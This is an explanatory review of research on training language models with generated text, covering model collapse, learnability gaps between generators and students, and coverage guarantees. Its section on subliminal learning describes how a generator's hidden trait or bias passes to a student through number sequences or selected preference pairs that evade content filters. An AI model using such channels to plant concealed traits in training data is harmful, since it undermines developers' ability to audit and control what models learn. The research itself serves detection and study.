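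Not every model needs the original data in its training set, as long as the sources are stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another's output. In this theory, a model collapses if an unstable source feeds into it, directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model generating that data depends only on stable sources. Much of today's rephrased web text is closer to that case than to a hundred rounds of replacing the training data with model output, because a fixed generator rewrites real pages. But if later models learn from web pages that earlier models wrote, and developers treat those pages as human text, the source may no longer be stable.

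### The dispute over "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some are based on the model's loss on real data, and differ on whether the loss has to rise at all, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others are based on the shape of the distribution, and count it as collapse when the variance falls to zero, rare cases vanish, whole types of example disappear or blur together, or the model produces things that real data would never contain. Under another definition, a model collapses when additional data stop improving it at the expected rate.

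Researchers who define collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator partly on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so they took the same plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

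The meaning of collapse can also shift within a paper. Shumailov's preprint defines early collapse as the loss of rare cases and late collapse as the blurring of distinct types of data. One of its theorems shows that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted, its average distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the mean drifting from its original value, so it demonstrates neither kind of collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to using averages at all, because developers go through only one sequence of models. It instead analyzes what happens with high probability in a single sequence.

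Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data each round. They still regard the disappearance of rare cases as a real threat. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment isn't independent, but the distinction matters for anyone judging a training set. If 1% of the test text concerns rare subjects, and the loss on that part starts at the same level as the rest and then doubles, the average loss rises by only 1%, which a developer who watches only the average could easily miss.

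### A game in which old output returns

Developers can't always tell which pages on the web came from a model. Racca and colleagues study this problem in the generation game described earlier, where the generator must eventually print only new strings from a secret language K, chosen from a known collection. In their *replay* version, each example the adversary shows must either belong to K or be a string the generator printed earlier, even if that string was a mistake. The adversary doesn't say which.

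The effect of replay depends on how strong a guarantee the generator must give:

- *Uniform* generation requires success after a fixed number of distinct examples, whichever language in the collection is K.
- *Non-uniform* generation lets that number depend on K, but not on the order of the examples.
- Generation *in the limit* lets the time of success depend on the order too. In return, the adversary must eventually show every string in K.
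- *Proper* generation in the limit asks the generator to name a language from the collection, all of whose strings must be in K. The adversary may replay any string from any language it has named.

The table shows when these guarantees remain achievable with replay. "Can fail" means that, for some collection of that size, the guarantee is achievable only without replay.

| Guarantee | Finite collection | Countable list | Any collection |
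|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Non-uniform | Intact | Can fail | Can fail |
| In the limit | Intact | Intact | Can fail |
| Proper, in the limit | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

The top row has a simple proof. Suppose an ordinary generator succeeds after d distinct examples when there is no replay. A modified generator can withstand replay by first repeating the first example it receives until d distinct examples have arrived. That first example must be genuine, since there was nothing to replay when it appeared. It is also the only string the adversary can replay during this *burn-in*, so all d examples are genuine. The modified generator then runs the ordinary one, which from then on prints only strings in K, so replaying its output does no harm.

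The failure in the second row occurs because a generator can't use burn-in without knowing how long to wait. Let one language contain all the positive integers. For each n, let the language Lₙ contain 1 to n, zero and all the negative integers. Suppose a generator met the non-uniform guarantee for this list of languages and needed three distinct examples when K is the positive integers. The adversary shows 1, 2 and 3, and the generator must print a new positive integer, say 4. The adversary then shows 4, so the generator must print another, say 5, and so on forever.

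These examples are also legal if K is L₃, because L₃ contains 1, 2 and 3 and every later example replays the generator's own output. The guarantee for L₃ must take effect after some number of distinct examples, and the replays eventually bring the total to that number. From then on, the generator must print new members of L₃, which can only be zero or negative integers. It can't do this and also keep printing positive integers, so no generator can meet the guarantee for both languages.

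The generator fails here even if it remembers everything it has printed. If it discards the replays, it still has only 1, 2 and 3, which fit both languages. Similarly, developers can use a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as generated, to find generated pages and remove them during data cleaning. But this doesn't add the new human text needed to settle what the old text left open. Removal also works only on pages that developers can recognise, which is harder once people have edited or paraphrased them.

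Generation in the limit does better because the adversary must eventually show every string in K, which guarantees fresh evidence. The generator still has to distinguish that evidence from replays of its own output. If K is L₃ and the generator has already printed 0, a 0 among the examples could be genuine or a replay. The algorithm that Racca and colleagues propose for countable lists therefore ignores any example it has printed before. It also avoids printing strings that would distinguish between the languages still in contention, so that those strings must be genuine when they appear among the examples.

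The practical equivalent would be filtering a model's output as well as its training data. But holding back certain strings could narrow a generator's text, and the effect of replay on breadth is still an open question. The game also assumes exact copies and a hostile adversary, whereas web text mixes human writing with output from many models, and nobody arranges it to cause the most harm.

### Information and computation

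One objection to the argument is that Shannon's theory, from which mutual information comes, does not account for the computation needed to draw conclusions from data. Suppose a corpus includes the fact that the Marlow Street bridge opened in 1931 and, elsewhere, that the town's mill opened four years after the bridge. A generator combines the two and writes that the mill opened in 1935. That sentence adds no Shannon information, because the corpus already implied it, but a student might need it to answer a question about the mill correctly.

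AlphaZero, a much larger example, learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without any human games. By Shannon's measure, its millions of practice games added no information, because the rules already determine which moves are best. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) rejects that conclusion, arguing that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the learner's training loss curve and its final loss.

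They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the answer each time. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and the models learned all there was to learn almost at once. Rule 30 produces something close to noise, and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving as training went on, and epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, so the computation used to generate data is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

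Earlier work made a similar point about language models. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's internal representation of a sentence contains no more information than the sentence itself, yet is much more useful to other models. It defines a measure of information relative to a particular learner, and the data processing inequality does not apply to this measure. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts the inequality but observes that more searching or a better representation can uncover consequences that fixed data already imply.

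This objection also affects how to read the result for open loops. Some of Li, Sun and Deng's best examples of external signals are proof checkers, which are fixed programs. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the axioms could predict all their verdicts, so in Shannon's strict sense they would add no information. They help because real models can't do that computation reliably. For mathematics and much of programming, a verifier mainly makes existing knowledge easier to reach, and a model might gain something even from its own unchecked reasoning. The limit of 0.53 bits still holds in full for a birthday or the opening date of a bridge, because no amount of reasoning can recover a date that the corpus neither states nor implies.

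Epiplexity does not measure truth or relevance. Finzi and colleagues warn that data can contain a lot of structure that is useless for a given task. An invented county history whose opening dates all followed an elaborate formula could teach a student a lot of structure without teaching any correct dates.

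## Can the student learn from the text it is given?

How much a model learns from a text depends on both the model and the text, which is why epiplexity takes the learner into account. Correct text from a strong generator can therefore be poor training data for a particular student.

### Strong generators and small students

The most direct evidence comes from mathematics. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama students on generated solutions to 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard collection. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of text. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, so Qwen2.5-3B has about 3 billion.

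The team first compared two generators with 32 billion parameters each, one that wrote long solutions in which it questioned and revised its own steps, and one that wrote short, direct solutions. It then compared a large and a small generator from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. The team used rejection sampling, which discards failed attempts, as STaR does. The table gives the difference, in points, in each student's average score on five mathematics tests. A negative number means the student learned more from the short solutions or from the small generator.

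| Student | Long solutions minus short | 72B generator minus 3B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Li and colleagues found that every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, while every larger student did better with long ones. They call this the *small model learnability gap*. Generator size had a weaker effect, and only the three smallest students learned more from the small generator.

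Some of these differences are noisy because two of the tests are contests with few problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, two problems on a 30-problem contest account for over 40% of the 3.1-point gap. But that student also scored lower with the long solutions on three of the other four tests, and the same pattern appears in both model families.

A student's existing knowledge matters as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues also found that after training on long solutions or on the large generator's solutions, the tokens that students favoured more than before were mostly stylistic, with the biggest changes in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A small student may therefore learn the style of careful reasoning without learning much of the reasoning. Mixing one part long solutions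 with four parts short ones helped. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with the mixture, compared with 43.4 with short solutions alone and 40.3 with long ones alone.

Length and generator size are indirect signs of how hard a solution is to learn from. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) instead used the probability that the student gave each solution before training. Two strong generators answered each problem in a mathematics collection. The team built one training set from the answers with the highest probability and another from those with the lowest.

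After one pass through the data, students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters scored higher on nearly all of ten tests when trained on likely answers than on unlikely ones. After five passes, likely answers were still better on most tests for the three smallest students. The 1.5-billion-parameter student, for example, scored 57.6 on MATH with likely answers and 44.4 with unlikely ones. But unlikely answers were now better for the two largest students, on six of the ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter student and on nine for the 8-billion-parameter one. In one example, the smallest student, trained on unlikely answers, repeated the question and then printed 2023 over and over.

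Each score is the best of 20 saved versions of the model, so the narrower margins may be luck. The students also differ in more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter model is a mathematics specialist and the 8-billion-parameter one belongs to a newer series. Even so, a developer who compared the two training sets after one pass would have picked the worse one for the two largest students.

### When the solution takes more computation than the student has

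A correct solution can also record more computation than the student can carry out. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, keep track of its answers and select the next prompt. A model in a harness can generate transcripts for the student to train on, but the student then has to solve new problems without the harness.

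In one experiment, a harness prompted Qwen3-1.7B to write several solutions to each competition problem and then combine them into better ones. With 85 calls per problem, the model got 43.6% right. A copy of the model, trained on the transcripts to answer in a single call, levelled off at about 36%. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Allowing a more complex correction added only 2.2 points, but using a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

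Gai and colleagues tested whether poor training caused the failure, using tiny models that had to produce nested brackets or solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. They varied the amount of training text, its format and the number of training steps, but only students larger than the generator caught up. A student the same size as the generator could match a simpler harness, which deleted a fixed number of tokens after each error and tried again, at least on problems like those in the training text.

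Gai and colleagues explain the gap with the problem of deciding whether any route leads from A to B on a map of one-way streets. The model inside the harness only has to look up whether a street leads from one junction to another. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, uses the model to check the streets leading out of each one, and stops when it reaches B or finds no new junctions. A student without the harness has to do all of this within a fixed number of layers. Assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computational complexity (NL ⊄ TC⁰), Gai and colleagues prove that no such student of reasonable size can do it for every map, even if it writes a short chain of reasoning first. The proof concerns maps of unlimited size, so it doesn't identify which real tasks are too hard for a given student.

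Writing out more steps gives a student more computation. In a modular arithmetic task, students that learned to write a long enough chain of steps matched and then beat a harness built around a model with a shorter chain. Each step in that task was one small calculation. Small students learned badly from long solutions to MATH problems, but those solutions contained doubts and changes of approach, and small students probably couldn't carry out many of the steps themselves.

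### Larger students and larger generators

Larger students also seem to gain more from generated text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, then added up to 32 rephrasings of each page, written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This lowered the loss on unseen web pages from 3.55 to 3.41. The team estimates that reaching the same loss with web text alone would have required 1.48 times as much of it.

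In the same comparison, a student five times as large had a lower loss than the small student without generated text, yet generated text reduced its loss by at least 0.06 more. If the text had helped only because a strong model was teaching a weak one, the larger student should have benefited less.

A larger generator helps up to a point. Kim and colleagues draw on preliminary experiments by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, who trained Llama models further on a small collection of articles and then asked questions about them. Rephrasings by a generator with 1 billion parameters were of little use and could make larger students worse. A generator with 8 billion parameters worked much better, but one with 70 billion added little more. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on its own rephrasings raised its accuracy by 16.6%, while repeated passes over the articles raised it by at most 3.5%. This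 doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the facts came from the articles.

The arrangement of the text also affects how much a student learns. Kim and colleagues normally shuffled the rephrased pages separately. When they joined all the versions of a page into one long document, their estimate of the data saving rose from 1.48 to 1.64 times. Part of the improvement came from longer training, because the student could train for longer on the joined documents before it began to overfit.

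### A student taught with unprompted text

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could improve without outside help. They took models that had just finished pretraining and gave them only the marker that opens a text, with no prompt. Each model generated text until it stopped or reached 1,024 tokens. The team removed passages that overlapped with the test questions but did not filter the text for quality or check its claims.

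Each training corpus contained about 5 million tokens. A student made 40 passes over it with a very low learning rate, so each update changed the model only slightly. The main student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it trained separately on text from four sources. From most to least helpful, these were:

- its own text
- text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series
- text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model from a later series with a different training recipe
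- text from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model of similar size from another family

The order was clearest on reasoning, mathematics and code. LLaMA's text often made the student worse. To test whether Qwen's text was better for any student, the team reversed the roles and trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B. LLaMA did no better than when it trained on its own text, and did worse on two tests. How useful a text was therefore depended on the pairing of source and student, which Alemohammad and colleagues call *compatibility*.

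The student's average loss per token before training did not explain why text from Qwen and LLaMA had different effects. This loss is low when the student assigns the text high probability. At the highest *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, the loss was 9.10 for Qwen's own text and 9.01 for LLaMA's. Qwen's text improved the student's reasoning, while LLaMA's left it unchanged or made it worse. With LLaMA as the student, the losses were again almost equal, at 8.88 and 8.93, and the two corpora again had different effects.

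These losses are very high. If they were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the student gave a typical token in either corpus a probability of less than 1 in 8,000. Web text is far more predictable. Even the small models that Kim and colleagues trained had a loss of about 3.5 on it. So much of the text generated at this temperature was probably hard to read, but Qwen2.5-0.5B still learned something useful from its own text.

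Similarity to the test questions didn't explain the gains either. The team split Qwen's text into two halves by how similar each sample was in meaning to the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Students trained on each half improved almost equally.

At the highest temperature, the Qwen student's score on GSM8K rose sharply at first and then fell back towards its starting point. On two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the gains levelled off after 20 to 30 passes but lasted. As a control, the team trained the same student on an equal amount of text from Common Corpus, a public multilingual collection. The student's mathematics didn't improve and its coding got steadily worse, so the low learning rate alone can't explain the gains.

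The same method did much less for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Training on its own text modestly raised its scores on multiple-choice tests, though training on Common Corpus often did as well or better. Its own text didn't improve its mathematics and made it considerably worse at code. The results cover only a few small models and standard tests, so the ranking of sources may not hold for other models or tests.

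### Does all synthetic data need verification?

These experiments are a counterexample to the claim that generated text is useful only after verification. Alemohammad and colleagues cite other counterexamples, including work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model improved at programming by training on its own unchecked solutions. Li and colleagues' results also show that verifying a solution doesn't ensure that a particular student will benefit from it. Small students learned less from long solutions, even though the team had filtered them.

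Verification also protects against problems that these experiments didn't measure. The team scored each student on tests after only one round of training, and didn't count false statements in the generated text.

Alemohammad and colleagues argue that this kind of training brings out abilities the model already has but doesn't fully use, without adding knowledge. They call this *latent capability resurfacing*. This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality, since the training introduced no outside information about the tasks. It would also explain the difference between the two students if only Qwen had gained mathematical ability in pretraining that could be drawn out. They cite a similar result by Shao and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen mathematics model with random or incorrect rewards. That model improved considerably, but LLaMA and OLMo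 models did not.

Kim and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained new models partly on unprompted text from an earlier model of the same kind, which improved the performance of a single model. They also averaged the predictions of several models, which usually lowers the loss. As they added models to the average, the loss approached a limit of 3.32 with the generated text and 3.31 without it, so the text gave no advantage that averaging didn't also provide. Text that an outside generator had rephrased from real pages lowered the limit by at least 0.12.

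Alemohammad and colleagues hypothesize that compatibility works because text from a related source pushes the student's parameters in a more useful direction, but nobody measured whether it does. Some of the gain might also come from the student getting better at the test format, which would be a limited ability.

This training can also make a model worse at reciting its pretraining data. In a separate experiment, the team gave Pythia models the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages from sources in their pretraining data and counted how many they completed word for word. After training on its own text at the higher of two learning rates, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 34 prose passages instead of 540, while its scores on several tests rose. The team presents the reduced recall as a benefit, because models that recite their training data can leak private information. The model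 could also lose facts that appeared only once in the original corpus, if it stores them as part of a remembered passage, but the team didn't test this.

### How hidden traits pass to the student

A generator can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach when it is closely related to the student. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) described this effect, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers tell the generator in its *system prompt* (a standing instruction) that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue sequences of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. A student built on the same base model trains on the remaining numbers. The instruction is not in the student's training data, but afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls in unrelated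 answers.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud's team got the same effect with code and written reasoning. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the number sequences, because they make no claims. Filtering out mentions of owls wouldn't help either, because the sequences contain none.

Later work disagrees about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving generator, using Qwen's default system prompt. When they tested the student with the same prompt, about 50% of its replies contained "wolf", compared with about 9% before training. Without the prompt, about 13% did. They found no sign of the effect in Llama 3.1,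 and concluded that it is too fragile to be a stable channel.

Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that LoRA itself is the cause, pointing out that it limits how freely the student can change. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training can adjust 16 million numbers separately, while the simplest LoRA correction, of rank 1, has only 8,000. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving generator, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA and 3% of the time with full training. Other ways of limiting the change, such as penalising large corrections, had a similar effect, though a developer might well use such limits in the hope of keeping unwanted traits out. The 87% is close to a worst case, because the team reported the result for the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly.

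More data also strengthened the effect, as long as the examples were new rather than repeated. Full training could pass on the trait too, but it needed far more examples than LoRA. So if full training fails to pass on the trait in a small experiment, that is weak evidence that it would fail with the much larger generated corpora that developers use.

One explanation for this transfer uses *steering vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that make a trait stronger. If adding the cat direction makes a model better at predicting the cat-lover's numbers, training on those numbers will tend to add a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits that were hard to induce with a steering vector, such as a love of giraffes, also did not transfer (the correlation between steering and transfer was 0.75). A model's steering vectors also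 improved its predictions most reliably on text from the same model, which would explain why transfer works best between closely related models.

The hidden signal does not have to depend on the order of the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the numbers with random draws from the distribution of first numbers in the biased generator's sequences. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared.

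Feng and colleagues found weak transfer through numbers between different base models, although Cloud's team had believed that it required a shared one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between models when the generator answers a broad range of questions. In one such method, called phantom transfer, a generator with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests, and then rules and a model-based judge remove answers that refer to the preference. Later investigators found that people and other models could often still detect the preference by reading the filtered data, so this signal is less hidden than the one in the numbers.

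A model can pass on a trait through text it didn't write. Feng and colleagues start with an existing set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They measure how much a biasing system prompt raises a model's preference for the preferred answer over the rejected one, and keep the pairs where the increase is largest. A student trained on these pairs can acquire the bias, although no single pair states it. The researchers selected the pairs for this purpose. A model that filters training data for quality might do something similar by accident, but these experiments don't show that it happens.

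*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed chains of models in which each student became the next generator. It found that once the first student had picked up a trait, the trait faded only slowly over later generations.

### What can be measured before training

Before training, a developer can get some guidance from the student's size, how closely it is related to the generator and the probability it assigns to the text. Small students tend to need shorter solutions, and answers to which the student already assigns high probability tend to help most in a short training run. But in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, neither average likelihood nor the generator's strength predicted which corpus would help.

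A more detailed measure looks at where the student and a stronger model disagree. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, used it to choose questions for a training method in which the student writes an answer and the stronger model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The measure gives each position in the answer the score

score = min(δ / δ_ref, 1) × ω

Here δ is the disagreement between the two models' probabilities, δ_ref is a fixed scale for it, and ω is the total probability the stronger model gives to the student's most likely tokens.

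Suppose the student's two most likely tokens are a plus sign, with probability 0.6, and a minus sign, with probability 0.3, and ω counts only these two. If the stronger model assigns them 0.1 and 0.8, ω is 0.9. The score can be high because the models disagree about tokens to which the student already assigns substantial probability. If the stronger model instead assigns 0.95 to a different symbol, ω is at most 0.05. The score is then low despite the large disagreement, because the student assigns that symbol little probability.

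Training on questions chosen this way raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics tests from 25.7 to 46.2, with a 4-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student scored 43.0 when it trained on an existing set of real questions. Sun and colleagues describe the measure as a stand-in for learning value, so selecting questions with it does not guarantee a gain. It also requires both models' token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not release.

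Hidden traits are harder to measure in advance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the parameter updates a text would cause were correlated with the steering vector used to give the generator its trait. Developers could eventually use this correlation to audit training data, but they would need to know which trait to look for.

The remaining questions need a trial run with the actual student, because a smaller one may respond differently to the same text. The developer has to test the student at several points in training, since some gains faded with more training and some advantages appeared only after several passes. The tests also need to cover more than the skill being taught. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up traits related to the generator's own, which a test for the original trait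 alone would miss. Direct questions can also mislead, as many of Feng and colleagues' students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked for one word, but mentioned the generator's favourite animal in answers to everyday questions.

A trial on a small sample can also miss hidden traits, because they transfer more strongly as the number of different examples grows. A student that shows no sign of a trait after 10,000 examples may still acquire it from the full corpus.

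## Does the generated text cover enough of the real task?

A model trained on generated text can learn everything in it and still fail at the real task because the text left out part of the task. Sufficiency depends on what the generator can get right and which real cases its text covers, and either can fall short without the other. A generator that can solve any school mathematics problem may write a million exercises on fractions and none on geometry. Another may cover every topic in the syllabus but get the geometry answers wrong.

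Suppose a housing office wants a small student model to sort tenants' messages into urgent and not urgent. Privacy rules keep the office from training the model on real messages, so a generator writes 100,000 labelled ones. The student gets 99% right on a fresh batch of generated messages. Its accuracy on real messages depends on how the generated and real messages overlap.

### When a synthetic score carries over

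In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Leroy Odunlami, Tobias Riedlinger and Hanno Gottschalk analyse yes-or-no tasks like this one. They distinguish cases where the real and synthetic distributions overlap fully, partially or not at all.

With full overlap, every kind of message tenants send also occurs in the generated text, though perhaps at a different rate. The *density ratio* for a kind of message is its frequency among real messages divided by its frequency among generated ones. If messages about gas leaks make up 5% of real messages and 1% of generated ones, the ratio is 5. A student that gets every gas leak message wrong and all the others right has an error rate of 1% on generated messages and 5% on real ones.

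If the density ratio never exceeds 5, the real error can't be more than five times the synthetic error. To get the real figure from the synthetic one, we weight each generated message by its density ratio:

real excess error = average over generated messages of (excess error × density ratio) ≤ 5 × synthetic excess error

*Excess error* is how much a classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier, which still makes some mistakes because some messages are ambiguous. An excess error of 1% on the synthetic data therefore means an excess error of at most 5% on the real data.

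The amount of generated data needed also depends on the ratio. Under Odunlami and colleagues' bound, halving the error from limited data takes 16 times as many examples if the ratio has a ceiling, and 256 times as many if it has no ceiling but its average square is finite. These are worst-case guarantees, and real training may need far less data.

They also tried a toy version with full overlap, in which the real points lay on a ring and the synthetic points were spread over a disk that contained it. Networks trained on synthetic points improved at about the same rate as networks trained on real ones. With small training sets, however, the results from synthetic points varied much more from run to run, because sometimes few of them fell on the ring. The team advises developers to generate many more synthetic examples than the number of real ones they would need.

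All of this assumes that the labels are right, or more precisely, that a given message has the same chance of being urgent whether a tenant or a generator wrote it. Suppose the generated messages match the real ones, so that the density ratio is 1 everywhere, but the generator mislabels 20% of them. A student that reproduces those labels has no error against the generator's labels but 20% error on real messages. Coverage and correct labels are therefore separate requirements, and improving one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

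A generator's consistency doesn't meet either requirement. *One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes probabilities that are coherent under a model's own assumptions from claims about how often something happens in the world. Drawing conclusions about the real distribution from the generator's requires further assumptions that coherent sampling doesn't supply.

### Cases that the generator never writes

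Now suppose that 10% of tenants write in a mixture of English and another language, and the generator never does, so the overlap is partial. A student with a perfect score on generated messages could get all of these real messages wrong, and the synthetic score would miss up to 10% real error. If the density ratio is at most 5 for the other messages and the synthetic excess error is 1%, those messages could add up to 5%, for a total real excess error of up to 15%.

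More generated data doesn't help when it all leaves out the same part of the task. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if the student's model class is flexible enough, it contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on the synthetic data and nearly as wrong as possible on the missing part. Even with unlimited synthetic data, no test on that data can distinguish this classifier from a good one, but a test on a few real messages can. If 10% of messages are of the missing kind, a random sample of 50 real messages will include at least one 99.5% of the time.

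Synthetic data can also be similar to real data without overlapping with it. Some theories measure the gap between the two distributions by how far the synthetic points would have to move to match the real ones (the Wasserstein distance). Suppose real cases fall only on the odd marks of a ruler and synthetic cases only on the even ones. As the marks get closer together, the distance shrinks towards zero, but no real case ever appears in the synthetic data. A classifier that can switch its answer between neighbouring marks could be right on every synthetic case and wrong on every real one.

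To rule out such classifiers, the theory limits how fast answers can change. A function is *Lipschitz* if its value changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. Odunlami and colleagues apply this condition both to the student's score, which is positive for "urgent" and negative otherwise, and to the true log-odds that a message is urgent. Around each point that the generator could produce and the student classifies correctly, they draw a ball of radius

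r = min( |student's score| / L₁, |true log-odds| / L₂ )

where L₁ and L₂ are the maximum rates of change. For example, if the student's score is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it can't reach zero within a distance of 1.5. If the true log-odds are 1 and can change by at most 1 per unit, the correct answer can't change within a distance of 1. The radius is the smaller of these, so the student gives the best possible answer for every real case within a distance of 1.

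The real excess error is then at most the share of real cases that lie outside all the balls. If 7% of real cases lie outside, the excess error is at most 7%, even with no overlap. But calculating the radius requires the true log-odds, which developers don't know. A tight limit on the student can also stop it from fitting the task well.

Students usually do better than the worst case, but their error depends heavily on which cases are missing. In another toy experiment, the team gradually moved the synthetic points away from the real ones. Moving them across the boundary between the two classes removed one class from the training data, and the error jumped almost at once to the level of random guessing. When the points moved along the boundary instead, both classes stayed in the data, and the typical network did much better than chance even after the synthetic and real points no longer overlapped.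 Results still varied widely between runs.

### A classifier that is right on generated images and wrong on real ones

The team then tested whether a nearly worst-case classifier exists for realistic data. They took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A model wrote a caption for each photograph, and four image generators drew pictures from the captions. Three generators drew one picture for every caption, and the fourth drew only 1,000 because it was slow, for a total of 32,200.

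Many of the generated pictures looked like photographs, but a neural network could tell them from real ones almost perfectly. Perfect accuracy would mean that the distributions of generated and real pictures did not overlap, so the team concluded that the two are probably mostly separate.

They next trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and incorrectly labelled photographs. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs, so testing it only on generated images would have made it look excellent.

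The developers of this classifier had to teach it the wrong answers for photographs, and Odunlami and colleagues say such a model would almost certainly never arise in ordinary training. To see what usually happens, they trained 90 network designs on generated images alone. The designs with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on photographs. For the best of the four generators, error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs (r² = 0.92).

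A strong correlation makes the synthetic score useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show how large the real error is. If every model's real error were four times its synthetic error, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic score would greatly understate the real error. The correlation must come from how neural networks tend to generalise, since the theory alone allows the opposite result. The team doesn't know why networks do so much better than the worst case.

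### From images to text

The density-ratio argument also works for text, because it uses nothing specific to images. The one technical difference is that a language model sampling from its full distribution gives every string some probability, so the overlap is complete in principle, unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens, as many do. Complete overlap helps little in practice. If one in 100 real messages is of a certain kind, but only one in a billion generated messages is, the density ratio is 10 million, and a corpus of 100,000 generated messages will almost certainly contain none of that kind.

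The Lipschitz guarantee is harder to apply. "There is a smell of gas" and "There is no smell of gas" differ by one word but need opposite answers, so the balls would have to be tiny if distance were measured by wording. The theory also covers only yes-or-no answers, but when a student writes free text, many different answers can be good. And because the experiments used only images and simple shapes, we can't infer from the 99.25% or the correlation how a text model would behave.

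Generated text can miss real cases. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared generated conversations between children and adults with natural ones. The vocabulary matched well, but the generated speech had far fewer broken-off and fragmentary sentences, a difference that a vocabulary count would not have shown. In a pilot study, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on examples made from real dialogues brought its output closer to the natural pattern.

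Kang and colleagues also found that word counts were a poor guide to how well text works as training data. Their generated text used a slightly narrower range of words than ordinary web pages, and the web pages were closer to the test text in word frequencies. Yet student models trained on a mixture of generated text and web pages had lower losses than those trained only on web pages.

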